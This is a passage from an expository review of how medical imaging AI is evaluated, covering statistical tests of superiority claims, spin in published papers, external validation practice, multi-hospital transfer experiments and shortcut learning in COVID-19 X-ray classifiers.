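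Christodoulou and colleagues calculated the probability of a false claim, which they define as the probability that the method ranked second is actually at least as good as the one ranked first, given the published scores. Their Bayesian calculation starts from a neutral assumption about the true accuracies and uses the test results to work out how plausible each possible value is. A p-value instead measures how often a lead at least this large would appear if the new method were no better.

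Suppose a new pneumonia model is right on 405 of 500 X-rays (81%) and an older one on 400 (80%). The meaning of this five-image lead depends on how often the two models are right on the same images. Christodoulou and colleagues call the share of images that both classify correctly the model congruence. If it is 67%, the 500 X-rays divide like this:

| | Older model right | Older model wrong |
|---|---|---|
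| New model right | 335 | 70 |
| New model wrong | 65 | 30 |

Both models are right or both are wrong on 365 images, so those images don't favour either model. On the other 135, one model is right on 70 and the other on 65, much as 135 tosses of a fair coin might split.

To turn this into a probability, let p₁ be the true share of images that only the new model gets right and p₂ the true share that only the older one gets right. The new model is better if p₁ is larger than p₂. Let n be the number of test images, and x₁ and x₂ the numbers observed in the two groups, here 70 and 65. If every combination of shares is equally plausible before the test, then after it p₁, p₂ and the remaining share follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to 1:

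(p₁, p₂, rest) ~ Dirichlet(x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1, n − x₁ − x₂ + 2)

A computer draws many sets of shares from this distribution and counts how often p₁ is no larger than p₂. In the example, this gives a probability of a false claim of about 33%. That is weak support for the claim that the new model is better, because the probability can't exceed 50% when the new model scored higher. Higher congruence makes the same lead more convincing. If both models were right on 395 images, the new model alone would be right on 10 more and the comparison model alone on 5, and the probability of a false claim would be about 11%.

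For segmentation, each image has a graded score, and congruence is the correlation r between the two models' Dice scores across images. The probability of a false claim comes from a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, as the chance of a value below −t, where

t = √n × lead / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' scores. With the median test set of 62 scans, a lead of 0.01, standard deviations of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.67, the probability is about 31%.

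Authors don't normally publish the congruence, so Christodoulou and colleagues had to estimate it. For classification, they ran five types of model on 12 imaging tasks and found a median of 0.67. For segmentation, they used the results of 19 methods from a public competition, and the median correlation was also 0.67. They also had to fill in many missing standard deviations. They could do the calculation only for papers that used a separate test set of known size and reported accuracy or Dice scores for at least two methods, which left 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers.

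The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of these classification papers and 53% of these segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. The 86% is the share of papers in which the evidence leaves more than a 5% chance that the claim is false, not the share of claims that are false. For the roughly 25 classification papers above 30%, the method implies that about 8 to 12 claims are wrong, but it doesn't show which. Segmentation papers do better despite their smaller test sets because a Dice score contains more information per image than a single right or wrong answer.

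The estimates for very accurate classifiers are probably too high. If two models are right on 93% and 92% of images, both must be right on at least 85%, so a congruence of 67% is impossible. In such cases Christodoulou and colleagues substitute the nearest possible value, here 85%. This implies that the models never fail on the same image, which is unlikely when some images are hard for any model. On 500 images it gives a probability of about 28%, compared with about 16% if both models failed on 25 of the images. The researchers' overall conclusion held when they repeated the analysis with lower and higher congruence. But their higher value, 83%, is also below 85%, so the check changes nothing in this case. Even so, with a lead of one percentage point on 500 images, the probability falls below 5% only if the older model was right on at most one image that the new one got wrong.

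Larger test sets would help. In Christodoulou and colleagues' simulations, supporting a lead of 0.01 required at least eight times the median test set for classification (about 4,000 images) and ten times the median for segmentation (about 620). Less accurate models can disagree more often, so they need larger test sets. For two models with accuracies of 81% and 80% and a congruence of 67%, testing on 4,000 X-rays would still leave a probability of about 11% that the lead is false. Reducing this to 5% would take about 7,300 X-rays.

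These calculations treat each model as fixed, although its score also depends on the random seed used in training. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added this variation to the formula. For segmentation, they add δ² for each model to the squared standard error of the lead, where δ is the standard deviation of a model's score over repeated training runs. If δ is 0.01 for both models, the probability of a false claim from a lead of 0.01 is about 24%, even with an unlimited number of test images. The variation between training runs alone gives the lead a standard deviation of √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014. In their simulations, only leads of more than about 0.03 were safe.

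The value 0.01 is a rough middle of published estimates, which range from 0.002 to 0.024 and come from test sets of 16 to 188 cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets, so their probabilities may be too high for those. The extra term belongs in the calculation when a paper claims that one method of building models is better than another, as most such papers do, but not when a hospital is choosing between two finished models.

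A surgical video test set can look much larger than it is, because thousands of frames may come from a few operations. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, compiled a catalogue of validation errors with 92 experts and found in a review of papers that the errors were widespread. Their experiments showed that ignoring how frames are grouped and ordered can make results look more certain than they are and can change which algorithm ranks first.

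Researchers also claim that their models are better than models they never ran. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, reviewed 62 papers from 2019 on models that predict cancer outcomes. In 32 of them, the researchers compared their model with published ones, and in 19 they declared theirs better. Only one of the 32 teams tested a published model on its own data. The others compared their score with the one in the original paper, which came from different patients. As the ovarian cancer and heart disease results showed, the AUC depends on how alike the patients are, so a higher AUC on a different dataset doesn't establish that a model is better. Comparisons within a paper had problems too, because researchers often compared a flexible model that could capture complex relationships with a basic regression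 that could not.

All of these claims compare a method with its rivals. Even a real lead of 0.01 on a shared test set implies very little about performance in a clinic, because performance can vary far more than that between groups of patients, as it did for the aneurysm model. Christodoulou and colleagues suspect that misleading comparisons help explain why hospitals adopt few AI models, but their survey did not test this.

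### Clinical advice without outside data

Claims about clinics need a different kind of check, because researchers may measure everything correctly and still recommend too much. Such claims are studied as spin, which is reporting that makes findings look stronger or more widely applicable than they are. Spin can be unintentional. *SPIN-PM* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for finding spin in studies of prediction models, with or without AI. A panel of eight researchers agreed on two categories. "Misleading interpretation" covers over- or understated performance. "Misleading transportability", the category closest to overgeneralised claims, covers unjustified claims that a model is ready for routine care or suits other populations and settings.

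Misleading transportability includes presenting a model as ready for routine use without mentioning that it needs further validation. The panel's example is a paper that recommended a model for finding patients with fatty liver disease, although the researchers had only developed it. The term also covers extending a model to a new outcome, setting or population that the study never examined. One development study, for example, suggested that its model could predict other conditions related to metabolic syndrome.

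The remaining practice is to overgeneralise from poor results instead of good ones. Researchers test someone else's model on one group of patients, get a poor result, and declare the model unfit, often to justify building their own. But a poor result on one dataset, like the worst one for the aneurysm model, may not be typical.

*Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research* (Yuan and Tan, 2025) adapted the framework to survey 423 medical AI studies from 2023. The studies came from three medical databases and covered diagnosis, prognosis and other uses. Of these, 101 (24%) made recommendations for clinical practice without external validation in the same study.

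The 24% figure comes from a simple rule that can overstate or understate the problem. It includes papers that recommend a model another team had already tested elsewhere, which may be reasonable. It leaves out papers whose only external test used one small, convenient dataset, although the earlier arithmetic shows how little one site can establish. The figure is a share of all 423 studies. The share among studies without external validation must be at least as high, but the published abstract doesn't give it.

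Of the 62 cancer papers Dhiman and colleagues reviewed, 21 proposed validating the model in other settings or populations as the next step, and 11 (18%) proposed clinical use. Six of those 11 papers had no external validation, only three had checked calibration, and none had measured clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model would do more good than harm.

### Strong wording

Dhiman and colleagues searched the 62 papers for words such as "novel", "excellent", "accurate" and "optimal", and judged whether the methods and results justified each use. They found at least one strong word that the evidence did not support in 35 papers (56%). Seventeen papers had such a word in the abstract, which is the only part that many doctors read.

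One title in their sample states that two patient characteristics "Accurately Predict Sentinel Lymph Node Metastasis in T2 Melanoma Patients". The word "accurately" is part of the problem, but the title would be a generalised claim in Peters and colleagues' sense even without it, because it is in the present tense and names no hospital or country.

Abstracts also left out results that would have tempered their claims. Of the 62 abstracts, 38 gave a measure of how well the model ranked patients, such as the AUC, but only three mentioned calibration and none mentioned clinical utility. Some papers also showed signs of selective reporting. One reported two of its five planned algorithms, and another reported only the "most robust" of four. Readers can't tell how much of the published score comes from choosing the best of several attempts.

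Dhiman and colleagues excluded imaging studies and studies that used genetic, molecular or speech data, so their 56% applies to models built from ordinary clinical records. Yuan and Tan's survey covers medical AI in general. They found strong statements, such as "clearly shows", in the main text of 71% of the studies and leading words in 9% of the titles. In 56% of the studies, the abstract's conclusions focused on significant results. They also counted qualifiers in 48% of the abstracts, but their examples are "might", which weakens a statement, and "very", which strengthens it, so that percentage is a poor measure of exaggeration.

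### External validation in name only

A paper with an external validation may still contain little evidence about other hospitals. Whittle, Legha and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of External Validation Studies Needs Improvement*, searched one medical database for cancer prediction models published in June and July 2023 and found 287 eligible studies. Only 89 (31%) included any external validation, and three of those validated an existing model without developing a new one. In 78 of the 89, researchers validated a model they had developed in the same paper, so they had an interest in a good result.

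The 31% depends on a generous definition that includes datasets the researchers had divided by time or place. These account for 32 of the 89 validations, and excluding them leaves 57 studies, or 20% of the total. Excluding them all would be too strict, because a split by place can test a model on new hospitals, so the share of studies with a test outside the original source probably lies between 20% and 31%.

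Most of the validations were also hard to interpret. Only 22 of the 89 papers explained how the researchers had calculated predictions for the new patients. Without that explanation, readers can't confirm that the researchers tested the finished model unchanged. One paper included a sample size calculation, 57 reported calibration, and 52 gave confidence intervals for the performance measures.

In 31 of the 89 studies, the validation data came in clusters, such as patients from several centres, but none of the researchers examined whether performance differed between centres or subgroups. This is perhaps the most wasteful omission the survey found, because separate results for each centre might have given a first estimate of between-site variation with almost no extra work. Whittle and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes treat external validation as a procedural step and think little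 about what they should learn from it.

Some authors apply the label to data that aren't external. *Item #27*, part of the guidance for METRICS, a quality score for studies that extract numerical features from medical images, illustrates this with two invented studies. In one, researchers at a single hospital train a model on 520 patients from 2017 to 2020 and call the 130 patients from 2021 their "external validation" cohort. In the other, they pool 900 patients from three hospitals and divide them at random into training and test sets. Although the data come from three hospitals, every test patient comes from a hospital that also supplied training patients.

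Neither study earns the METRICS point for external testing, but the first would count as an external validation under TRIPOD+AI. A survey of mislabelled validations would therefore give different totals under the two rules. Random splits are a clearer case, since no guideline discussed here accepts them as external. The seven infection studies mentioned earlier had random splits mislabelled as external.

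### Claims to match clinicians

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies, published up to June 2019, that compared deep learning models for medical images with at least one expert. The abstracts of 61 studies described the AI as comparable to clinicians or better. Of these, 23 called it superior, and none of the 23 mentioned that further prospective trials were needed.

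The comparisons were narrower than such sentences suggest. Only nine of the 81 studies were prospective, meaning that researchers collected cases as the study went along, and only six took place in a real clinical setting. The median number of experts per study was four. In 33 studies all the human readers saw only the image, although in practice a doctor usually also knows the patient's symptoms and history. This was fair to the software, which also had only the image, but a hospital has to choose between the software and a doctor with the full record.

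The test sets were also unlike ordinary practice. Their median size was 337 cases, and in studies with a yes-or-no diagnosis the median share of diseased cases was 44%. A test set with both values would have about 148 diseased cases, and a model that flagged 133 of them would have a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 94%. A panel of doctors could score several points higher or lower without the difference being statistically significant. Calling the two "comparable" on that basis treats a failure to find a difference as evidence that none exists.

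Seven of the 81 papers said that doctors could now use the algorithm in practice, but only two of those seven algorithms had been tested prospectively in a real clinical setting. Nagendran and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of a system that diagnoses cataracts in children. The system was right in 98% of cases in an earlier non-randomised test, but in the trial it was right in 87%, compared with 99% for senior consultants.

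The review is dated because its studies predate most current systems. Later reviews are narrower and count different things. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024) covered skin cancer and included 31 studies of images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The AI did better than clinicians in 19 studies, about equally well in nine, and worse than specialists in three. Among the 18 studies that classified lesions as benign or malignant, the AI did better in 11, but the difference was statistically significant in only six.

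The groups of clinicians that models are compared with may have grown. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* (2025), a review of 56 cancer models, found that researchers had compared 40 of them with clinicians, using an average of 12 clinicians per model. That average is hard to compare with a median of four, because the groups ranged from one clinician to 109 and a few large ones raise the average. The review also selected models that had already been externally validated, so its sample is better than the field as a whole.

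Claims that AI outperforms clinicians can also lack a suitable statistical test. According to *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* (2026), AI reached a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 88% in eight studies that compared it with clinicians on the same patients. The clinicians reached 77% and 80%. This sizeable lead may well be real, but none of the eight studies included a formal paired test, which would compare the AI and the clinicians patient by patient and rest on the cases where they disagreed, as in the table of 500 X-rays. The studies also differed in scan type, algorithm and the clinicians' experience. According to a comment in a medical journal, *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors*, such claims often lack specificity and context. For example, "better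 than clinicians" may mean better than four trainees who read scans from one hospital without the patients' notes.

### How reliable the counts are

Some of these counts depend much more on judgement than others. Two reviewers will nearly always agree on whether a paper reports a confidence interval or a significance test, but whether the word "powerful" is justified is a matter of opinion. Andaur Navarro and colleagues warn that assessments of spin will remain partly subjective, and advise anyone who uses their framework in a survey to measure how well the reviewers agree. They also stress that the framework isn't a scoring tool and can't establish whether spin was deliberate.

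In Dhiman and colleagues' survey, two researchers independently extracted the data from every paper. In Yuan and Tan's, one reviewer coded the papers, and a second repeated the coding only where the first was uncertain. Their abstract gives no measure of agreement between the two. A strict or lenient first reviewer could have substantially shifted percentages such as the 71% for strong statements. The 24% for clinical advice is probably more reliable, because one of its criteria, the absence of external validation, is a matter of fact.

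Surveys are risky to compare because their definitions differ. The share of papers whose authors considered a model ready for clinical use was 9% in Nagendran and colleagues' review, 18% in Dhiman and colleagues' and 24% in Yuan and Tan's. These figures do not establish a worsening trend, because the first review covered image models that researchers had compared with experts, the second covered cancer models that used no images, and the third covered all kinds of medical AI and counted recommendations by a different rule. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* (2026), a survey of research on hip and knee replacement, likewise notes that broader definitions of spin may produce higher rates in its field.

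The samples are limited too. MICCAI is a conference for new methods, where authors are expected to compare algorithms, so the 347 papers may not resemble those in clinical journals. Whittle and colleagues' survey covers two months of cancer research, and several other surveys included only papers in English. Dhiman and colleagues found no study protocol for any of their 62 papers, so they could compare the results only with the methods section, which the authors may have written after seeing the results. Such surveys miss analyses left out of the papers, so they probably undercount selective reporting.

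A survey of wording also can't establish whether a model would work elsewhere. To find out, researchers have to run the same model there.

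## Experiments that test one model at several hospitals

In external validation at several hospitals, researchers train a model on data from one hospital, freeze it, and test it on data from the others. The strictest version also keeps the operating threshold fixed. The difference between the scores at the other hospitals and the score on the first hospital's hold-out set estimates how much the hold-out score overstates or understates performance at the other hospitals.

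### Pneumonia at three American hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the founding study of this kind in radiology. The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, and kept all the Indiana X-rays for testing.

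| Trained on | AUC on home hold-out set | AUC elsewhere | Statistically significant fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai | Yes |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 in Indiana | No |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at the NIH | Yes |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 in Indiana | No |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana | Yes |

The AUC was lower at hospitals outside the training data in all five comparisons, and in three of them the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. The other two are weak evidence of successful transfer. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the NIH network's AUC there runs from 0.64 to 0.81, which is compatible with no drop or with a drop of 0.1.

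The network trained on both hospitals had the highest hold-out AUC, 0.931, but that figure is misleading. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The pooled figure is higher because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at the NIH (1.2%). About 91% of the pneumonias in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. Zech and colleagues also tested a rule that ignores the images, giving every Mount Sinai X-ray the same score and every NIH X-ray a lower one. Its AUC on their test set was 0.861.

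A network could apply the same rule if it could tell the hospitals apart, and a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the source of an X-ray was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). To test whether differences in prevalence affected the pneumonia score, they drew samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied how common pneumonia was in each, while keeping it at 5% overall. When prevalence was equal at both hospitals, the pneumonia network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test data. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the pooled score rose, but performance in Indiana did not improve.

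The study tested how well the networks ranked cases more strictly than it tested decisions made at a threshold. Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test set to reach 95% sensitivity, so their results don't show how a network would perform at a hospital using a threshold set elsewhere. They also published calibration slopes, which equal 1 when observed frequencies rise in step with predicted risks. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network tested at the NIH and 10.4 for the NIH network tested at Mount Sinai.

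### Four archives and seven networks

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, extended the design to every pairing of four public archives: CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, ChestX-ray14 from the NIH and PadChest from a Spanish hospital. They matched six categories across the archives, such as pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and "no finding". They trained seven types of network on each archive and tested each trained network on all four. The table shows AUCs averaged over the seven networks.

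| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (Stanford) | **0.81** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.52 | **0.86** | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 0.51 | 0.62 | **0.90** | 0.82 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | **0.94** |

The home scores, in bold, are all above 0.8, while several of the others are barely better than chance. In 81 of the 84 tests away from home, the network's AUC was lower than in its home test.

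Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of archives used for training and testing matters more than the type of network. The averages support this, but networks also differed greatly within a pair. Of the seven networks trained in Boston and tested in Spain, the worst had an AUC of 0.49 and the best 0.86. Each network was trained only once, so this spread may come from the networks' designs or from random variation between training runs, like the variation among D'Amour and colleagues' ten copies of the eye disease model.

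The researchers set thresholds on data from each network's original site and kept them at the new site, where most networks flagged nearly everyone. One network trained on PadChest averaged 99.7% sensitivity and 0.5% specificity on CheXpert, so a hospital using it would get warnings about almost every healthy patient.

The labels were another weakness, because a network's score reflected errors in the labels as well as its own. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, sometimes misreading "no evidence of pneumonia" as pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, with equal numbers from each category, and the radiologists agreed with between 49% and 59% of the labels. For 70 of the CheXpert images, at least one radiologist disagreed with the label, and in 64 of these the original report supported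 the radiologists.

### Tuberculosis: 0.999 at home and 0.629 elsewhere

Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, audited AI models for tuberculosis screening and found that performance fell steeply on X-rays from outside the training collection. They trained five copies of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 5,280 X-rays from a public collection called TBX11K, using a different random seed for each, and averaged the copies' scores. This ensemble had an AUC of 0.999 on 1,800 other TBX11K images, which the researchers had not used for training or for choosing a version. Its AUC was 0.629 both on 662 X-rays from Shenzhen in China and on 138 from Montgomery County in the United States.

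The outside tests should have been easier in one respect, because the people without tuberculosis in the Shenzhen and Montgomery sets had normal X-rays, whereas half of those in the home test had some other abnormality. Harder comparison patients therefore can't explain the fall in performance.

Public collections sometimes reuse one another's images, and images in both the training data and an outside test would inflate the outside score. Akhtar and colleagues reduced every image to a 64-bit fingerprint and treated two images from different collections as possible duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most four bits. They found 249 such pairs, involving 313 images. They did not check whether these were true duplicates, so they removed all 313 images and retrained the five copies.

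| Test set after removals | Original ensemble | Retrained ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| TBX11K | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Shenzhen | 0.633 | 0.733 |
| Montgomery | 0.627 | 0.678 |

The first column of scores is almost the same as before the removals, so the suspected duplicates had not inflated the outside results. The gains from retraining are harder to interpret. Only 166 of the 6,600 images available for training and model selection were removed, and two of the five copies got worse on each outside set. In Shenzhen the average change for a single copy was 0.075, with a standard deviation of 0.130. The 95% confidence interval for the ensemble's gain there is 0.073 to 0.128, but it treats both ensembles as fixed, so it leaves out random variation between training runs. The retrained ensemble still scored about 0.27 lower in Shenzhen than at home, and 0.32 lower in Montgomery.

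The same audit shows that the choice of comparison patients can change an AUC as much as a change of hospital. Akhtar and colleagues tested ready-made medical models that score an X-ray by how well it matches a written description of tuberculosis. One of them, MedSigLIP, had an AUC of 0.953 when distinguishing 200 tuberculosis cases from healthy people, but 0.647 when distinguishing the same cases from people with other abnormalities. Thresholds also transferred badly. The researchers set thresholds for three medical models and one general-purpose model to catch 95% of tuberculosis in the TBX11K training images, then applied them to four test sets. Sensitivity stayed at 95% or more in four of the 16 combinations of model and test set, and in two of those four the model flagged more than 95% of the people without tuberculosis.

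### A Thai system that transferred well

The main counterexample is Inspectra CXR version 5, described in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026). Its developers used 874,858 chest X-rays taken at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok between 2010 and 2019, and held out 19,871 of them for testing. The system's average AUC over nine conditions was 0.994 on the held-out X-rays and 0.970 on 5,992 X-rays from 13 hospitals across Thailand, a fall of only 0.024.

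Sensitivity fell further, from 92.4% to 82.2%, so the share of missed findings more than doubled. Specificity fell from 98.6% to 95.9%. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, sensitivity dropped from 91% to 67%, although the outside set had only 118 such cases. The system still ranked patients well, as measured by AUC, so Chamveha and colleagues blame the threshold, which they had set on Siriraj data. Their explanation fits the earlier arithmetic on shifted scores. It also means that a hospital would need to choose its own threshold before relying on the system.

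The researchers reported one pooled result for the 13 hospitals. Thirteen separate results would have been enough to usefully estimate how much performance varied between sites. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the system did about equally well everywhere or very well at most sites and poorly at two or three.

Their claim that the system can "earn the trust of practicing radiologists" has weaker support. Five radiologists used the system for more than two months and gave it a usability score of 89 out of 100. The reported 93.6% agreement with radiologists includes partial matches and 856 cases in which a radiologist had to add a finding that the system missed. The radiologists and the system fully agreed in 15,737 of 19,871 cases, or 79%.

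### Why the results differ

The Thai system had more training data than the others, with about 160 times as many images as the tuberculosis network. More data may well help, but size alone is a poor guide to how well a model transfers. In Rafferty and Rajan's experiment, training on the largest archive, MIMIC-CXR, led to the lowest average AUC elsewhere (0.58), while the smallest, CheXpert, led to 0.62. After filtering, their archives held only about 14,000 to 36,000 images each, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from hundreds of thousands.

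All the Thai test hospitals were in the country where the system was trained, so their patients, equipment and reporting habits were probably more alike. But networks can still perform poorly when moved within one country. Those moved between Stanford and Boston averaged 0.63 in one direction and 0.52 in the other, while those moved between the NIH and Spain averaged 0.82 and 0.81.

Labels are a more likely explanation. Radiologists reviewed the labels in the Thai test sets, and *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) shows the effect of good labels. The study trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For the same findings, the first network, a DenseNet-121, had a lower AUC at Stanford than at the NIH (0.824 against 0.857) but a higher one in Hanoi (0.893 against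 0.829). The Hanoi labels were the consensus of five radiologists, while software had extracted the NIH labels from reports, so the NIH score was probably too low.

This study also conflicts sharply with the table of four archives, where networks trained on NIH images had an average AUC of 0.51 on Stanford images, no better than chance. Here, a network that was also trained on NIH images and tested on Stanford images reached 0.824. Chapagai and colleagues used radiologists' labels for the Stanford images, but that can't fully explain the difference, because networks trained at Stanford could predict the software's labels with an AUC of 0.81. The two teams also chose different findings, trained on different numbers of images and followed different training procedures. The size of the fall in performance therefore depends on more than which two hospitals are compared.

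The result can also depend on who runs the test. Three of the six researchers behind the Thai study work for Perceptra, which develops the system, so they had an interest in finding a small drop. The academic teams trained networks to study transfer and put less effort into building a good product. Akhtar and colleagues say that a different training collection or method might have transferred better than theirs. Their result may therefore overstate the drop for a carefully developed system, while the Thai result may understate it. None of these experiments had an independent team test a finished commercial system. None varied training size, country, labels or tester alone, so they can't show which of the four made the Thai result so much better.

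### Whether heatmaps can flag errors

If a model makes more errors at a new hospital, a warning about individual errors would be valuable. Developers often display a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of the image that contributed most to the score, hoping that doctors will distrust a result when the highlighted area makes no sense. Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea on 303,768 decisions per network, where each decision was about one finding on one X-ray.

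The plausibility score for each heatmap was the share of the heat that fell on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the heat, the score is 1.6, and evenly spread heat gives 1. The typical score for the DenseNet-121 was about 1.6 for correct and wrong flags alike. A randomly chosen correct flag had a more plausible heatmap than a randomly chosen wrong one 48% of the time at the NIH, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

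A simpler signal, the network's confidence, worked better at every site. Measured as the distance between the network's score and the threshold, it separated correct from wrong flags 61% to 69% of the time. The researchers had decided in advance to test whether heatmaps added anything to confidence. Across both networks and all three sites, the upper end of the confidence interval for the gain in AUC never exceeded 0.011. Adding heatmaps made error detection worse for the DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, because concentrated heatmaps were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

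Filtering by confidence helped only modestly. In Hanoi, 57% of the DenseNet-121's flags were wrong, and keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42%. Filtering also did not correct an unsuitable threshold. At Stanford, the DenseNet-121 flagged just one of 121 X-rays with pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), even though it ranked these X-rays reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.83. No doctors read the heatmaps in the study, so it is unclear whether a radiologist could get more from them than this measure of plausibility captures.

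### From adults to children

A claim about "chest X-rays" also covers children, whose anatomy and diseases differ from those of adults. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) trained eight networks on adult X-rays from the Hanoi archive and tested them on a separate archive of children's X-rays. Six were foundation models, which had already learned general visual features from very large image collections. They adapted each network in three ways, ranging from adjusting only its last layer to retraining all of it.

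The AUC fell by more than 0.10 from adults to children in all 24 combinations. The best result on children was 0.80, from the network RAD-DINO, which reached 0.92 on adults. Adult scores did not reliably predict how far the AUC would fall. BioViL-T, with only its last layer adjusted, had an AUC of 0.81 on adults and 0.39 on children, which is worse than chance.

Age is an obvious explanation, and Rafferty and Rajan's results support it somewhat. On Stanford's own test images, one of their networks had an AUC of 0.88 for patients aged 40 to 64 but only 0.60 for those under 40. However, the two archives were also labelled differently. The adult training labels counted a disease as present if any of three radiologists reported it, whereas a single radiologist labelled each child's X-ray. Some diseases were also rare among the children, which makes the AUCs for those diseases unstable. Inácio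 and colleagues therefore say they can't separate the effect of age from other differences between the archives.

### What the design leaves open

The problem described for age affects the whole design. When a model moves from one archive to another, the machines, patients, prevalence and labels usually all change together, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, for example, all the Hanoi X-rays were taken from back to front, while nearly two in five of the NIH test images were taken from front to back. The labels differed as well, and comparing AUCs can't show how much of the rise came from each difference. Zech and colleagues name this problem as the main limitation of their own study.

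Like the intensive-care studies that relied on MIMIC, these six studies mostly used published archives, and several used the same ones. Three used NIH images and three used the adult archive from Hanoi, including one that used both. All six found imperfect transfer, but because of this overlap they amount to fewer than six independent pieces of evidence. They also provide little evidence about small hospitals that have never released their images.

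The scores also can't show any effect on patients' care, because the researchers ran the models on past X-rays.

To find out why a model performs worse at another hospital, researchers have to vary one difference between the hospitals and hold the others constant, as Zech and colleagues did with prevalence.

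## Experiments that isolate a cause: shortcuts, scanners and labels

Researchers have run controlled experiments on four suspected causes of poor transfer: shortcuts, leakage of patients from the training data into the test data, scanner settings, and labels. Leakage inflates the score at the first hospital, while different scanner settings lower the score at other hospitals. A shortcut can do both, and different labels can change either score even when the model stays the same.

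### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of the disease. The hospital an X-ray came from could have been a shortcut for Zech and colleagues' networks. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers got X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected people from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources, even the style of the letter marking the left or right side of the body, then identified the infected patients.

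DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this situation in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of infected patients, many cropped from figures in journal articles, with 112,120 X-rays from the NIH archive. Their second, from the Valencia region of Spain, combined 1,596 X-rays of infected patients from several hospitals with 96,270 other X-rays from a single hospital. Networks trained on either dataset did well on held-out images from that dataset but poorly on the other dataset. Networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second.

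A drop in performance alone doesn't establish that a network uses shortcuts, so the researchers looked for the cues the networks used. Saliency maps often highlighted the side markers, arrows drawn on the images, and the image edges. The researchers also trained generative networks to make X-rays of uninfected people resemble those of infected patients, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite group.

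In the most direct test, DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand, swapping only the side markers between an image of an infected patient and one of an uninfected person. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected person and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these raised the uninfected person's odds by as much, and none lowered the infected patient's odds by as much. The test isolates the marker as a cause, but only for one pair of images. Heatmaps did badly at catching individual errors in Chapagai and colleagues' study, but here they served a more modest purpose by suggesting a cue that the researchers could then check.

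An external test can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, at both the original and the new hospitals. If men were more often infected in both places, a network that relied on sex would keep some of its score. They conclude that signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance. This conclusion is less certain than the marker result because it attributes the whole drop in performance on the second dataset to shortcuts, and differences in image quality may have caused some of it.

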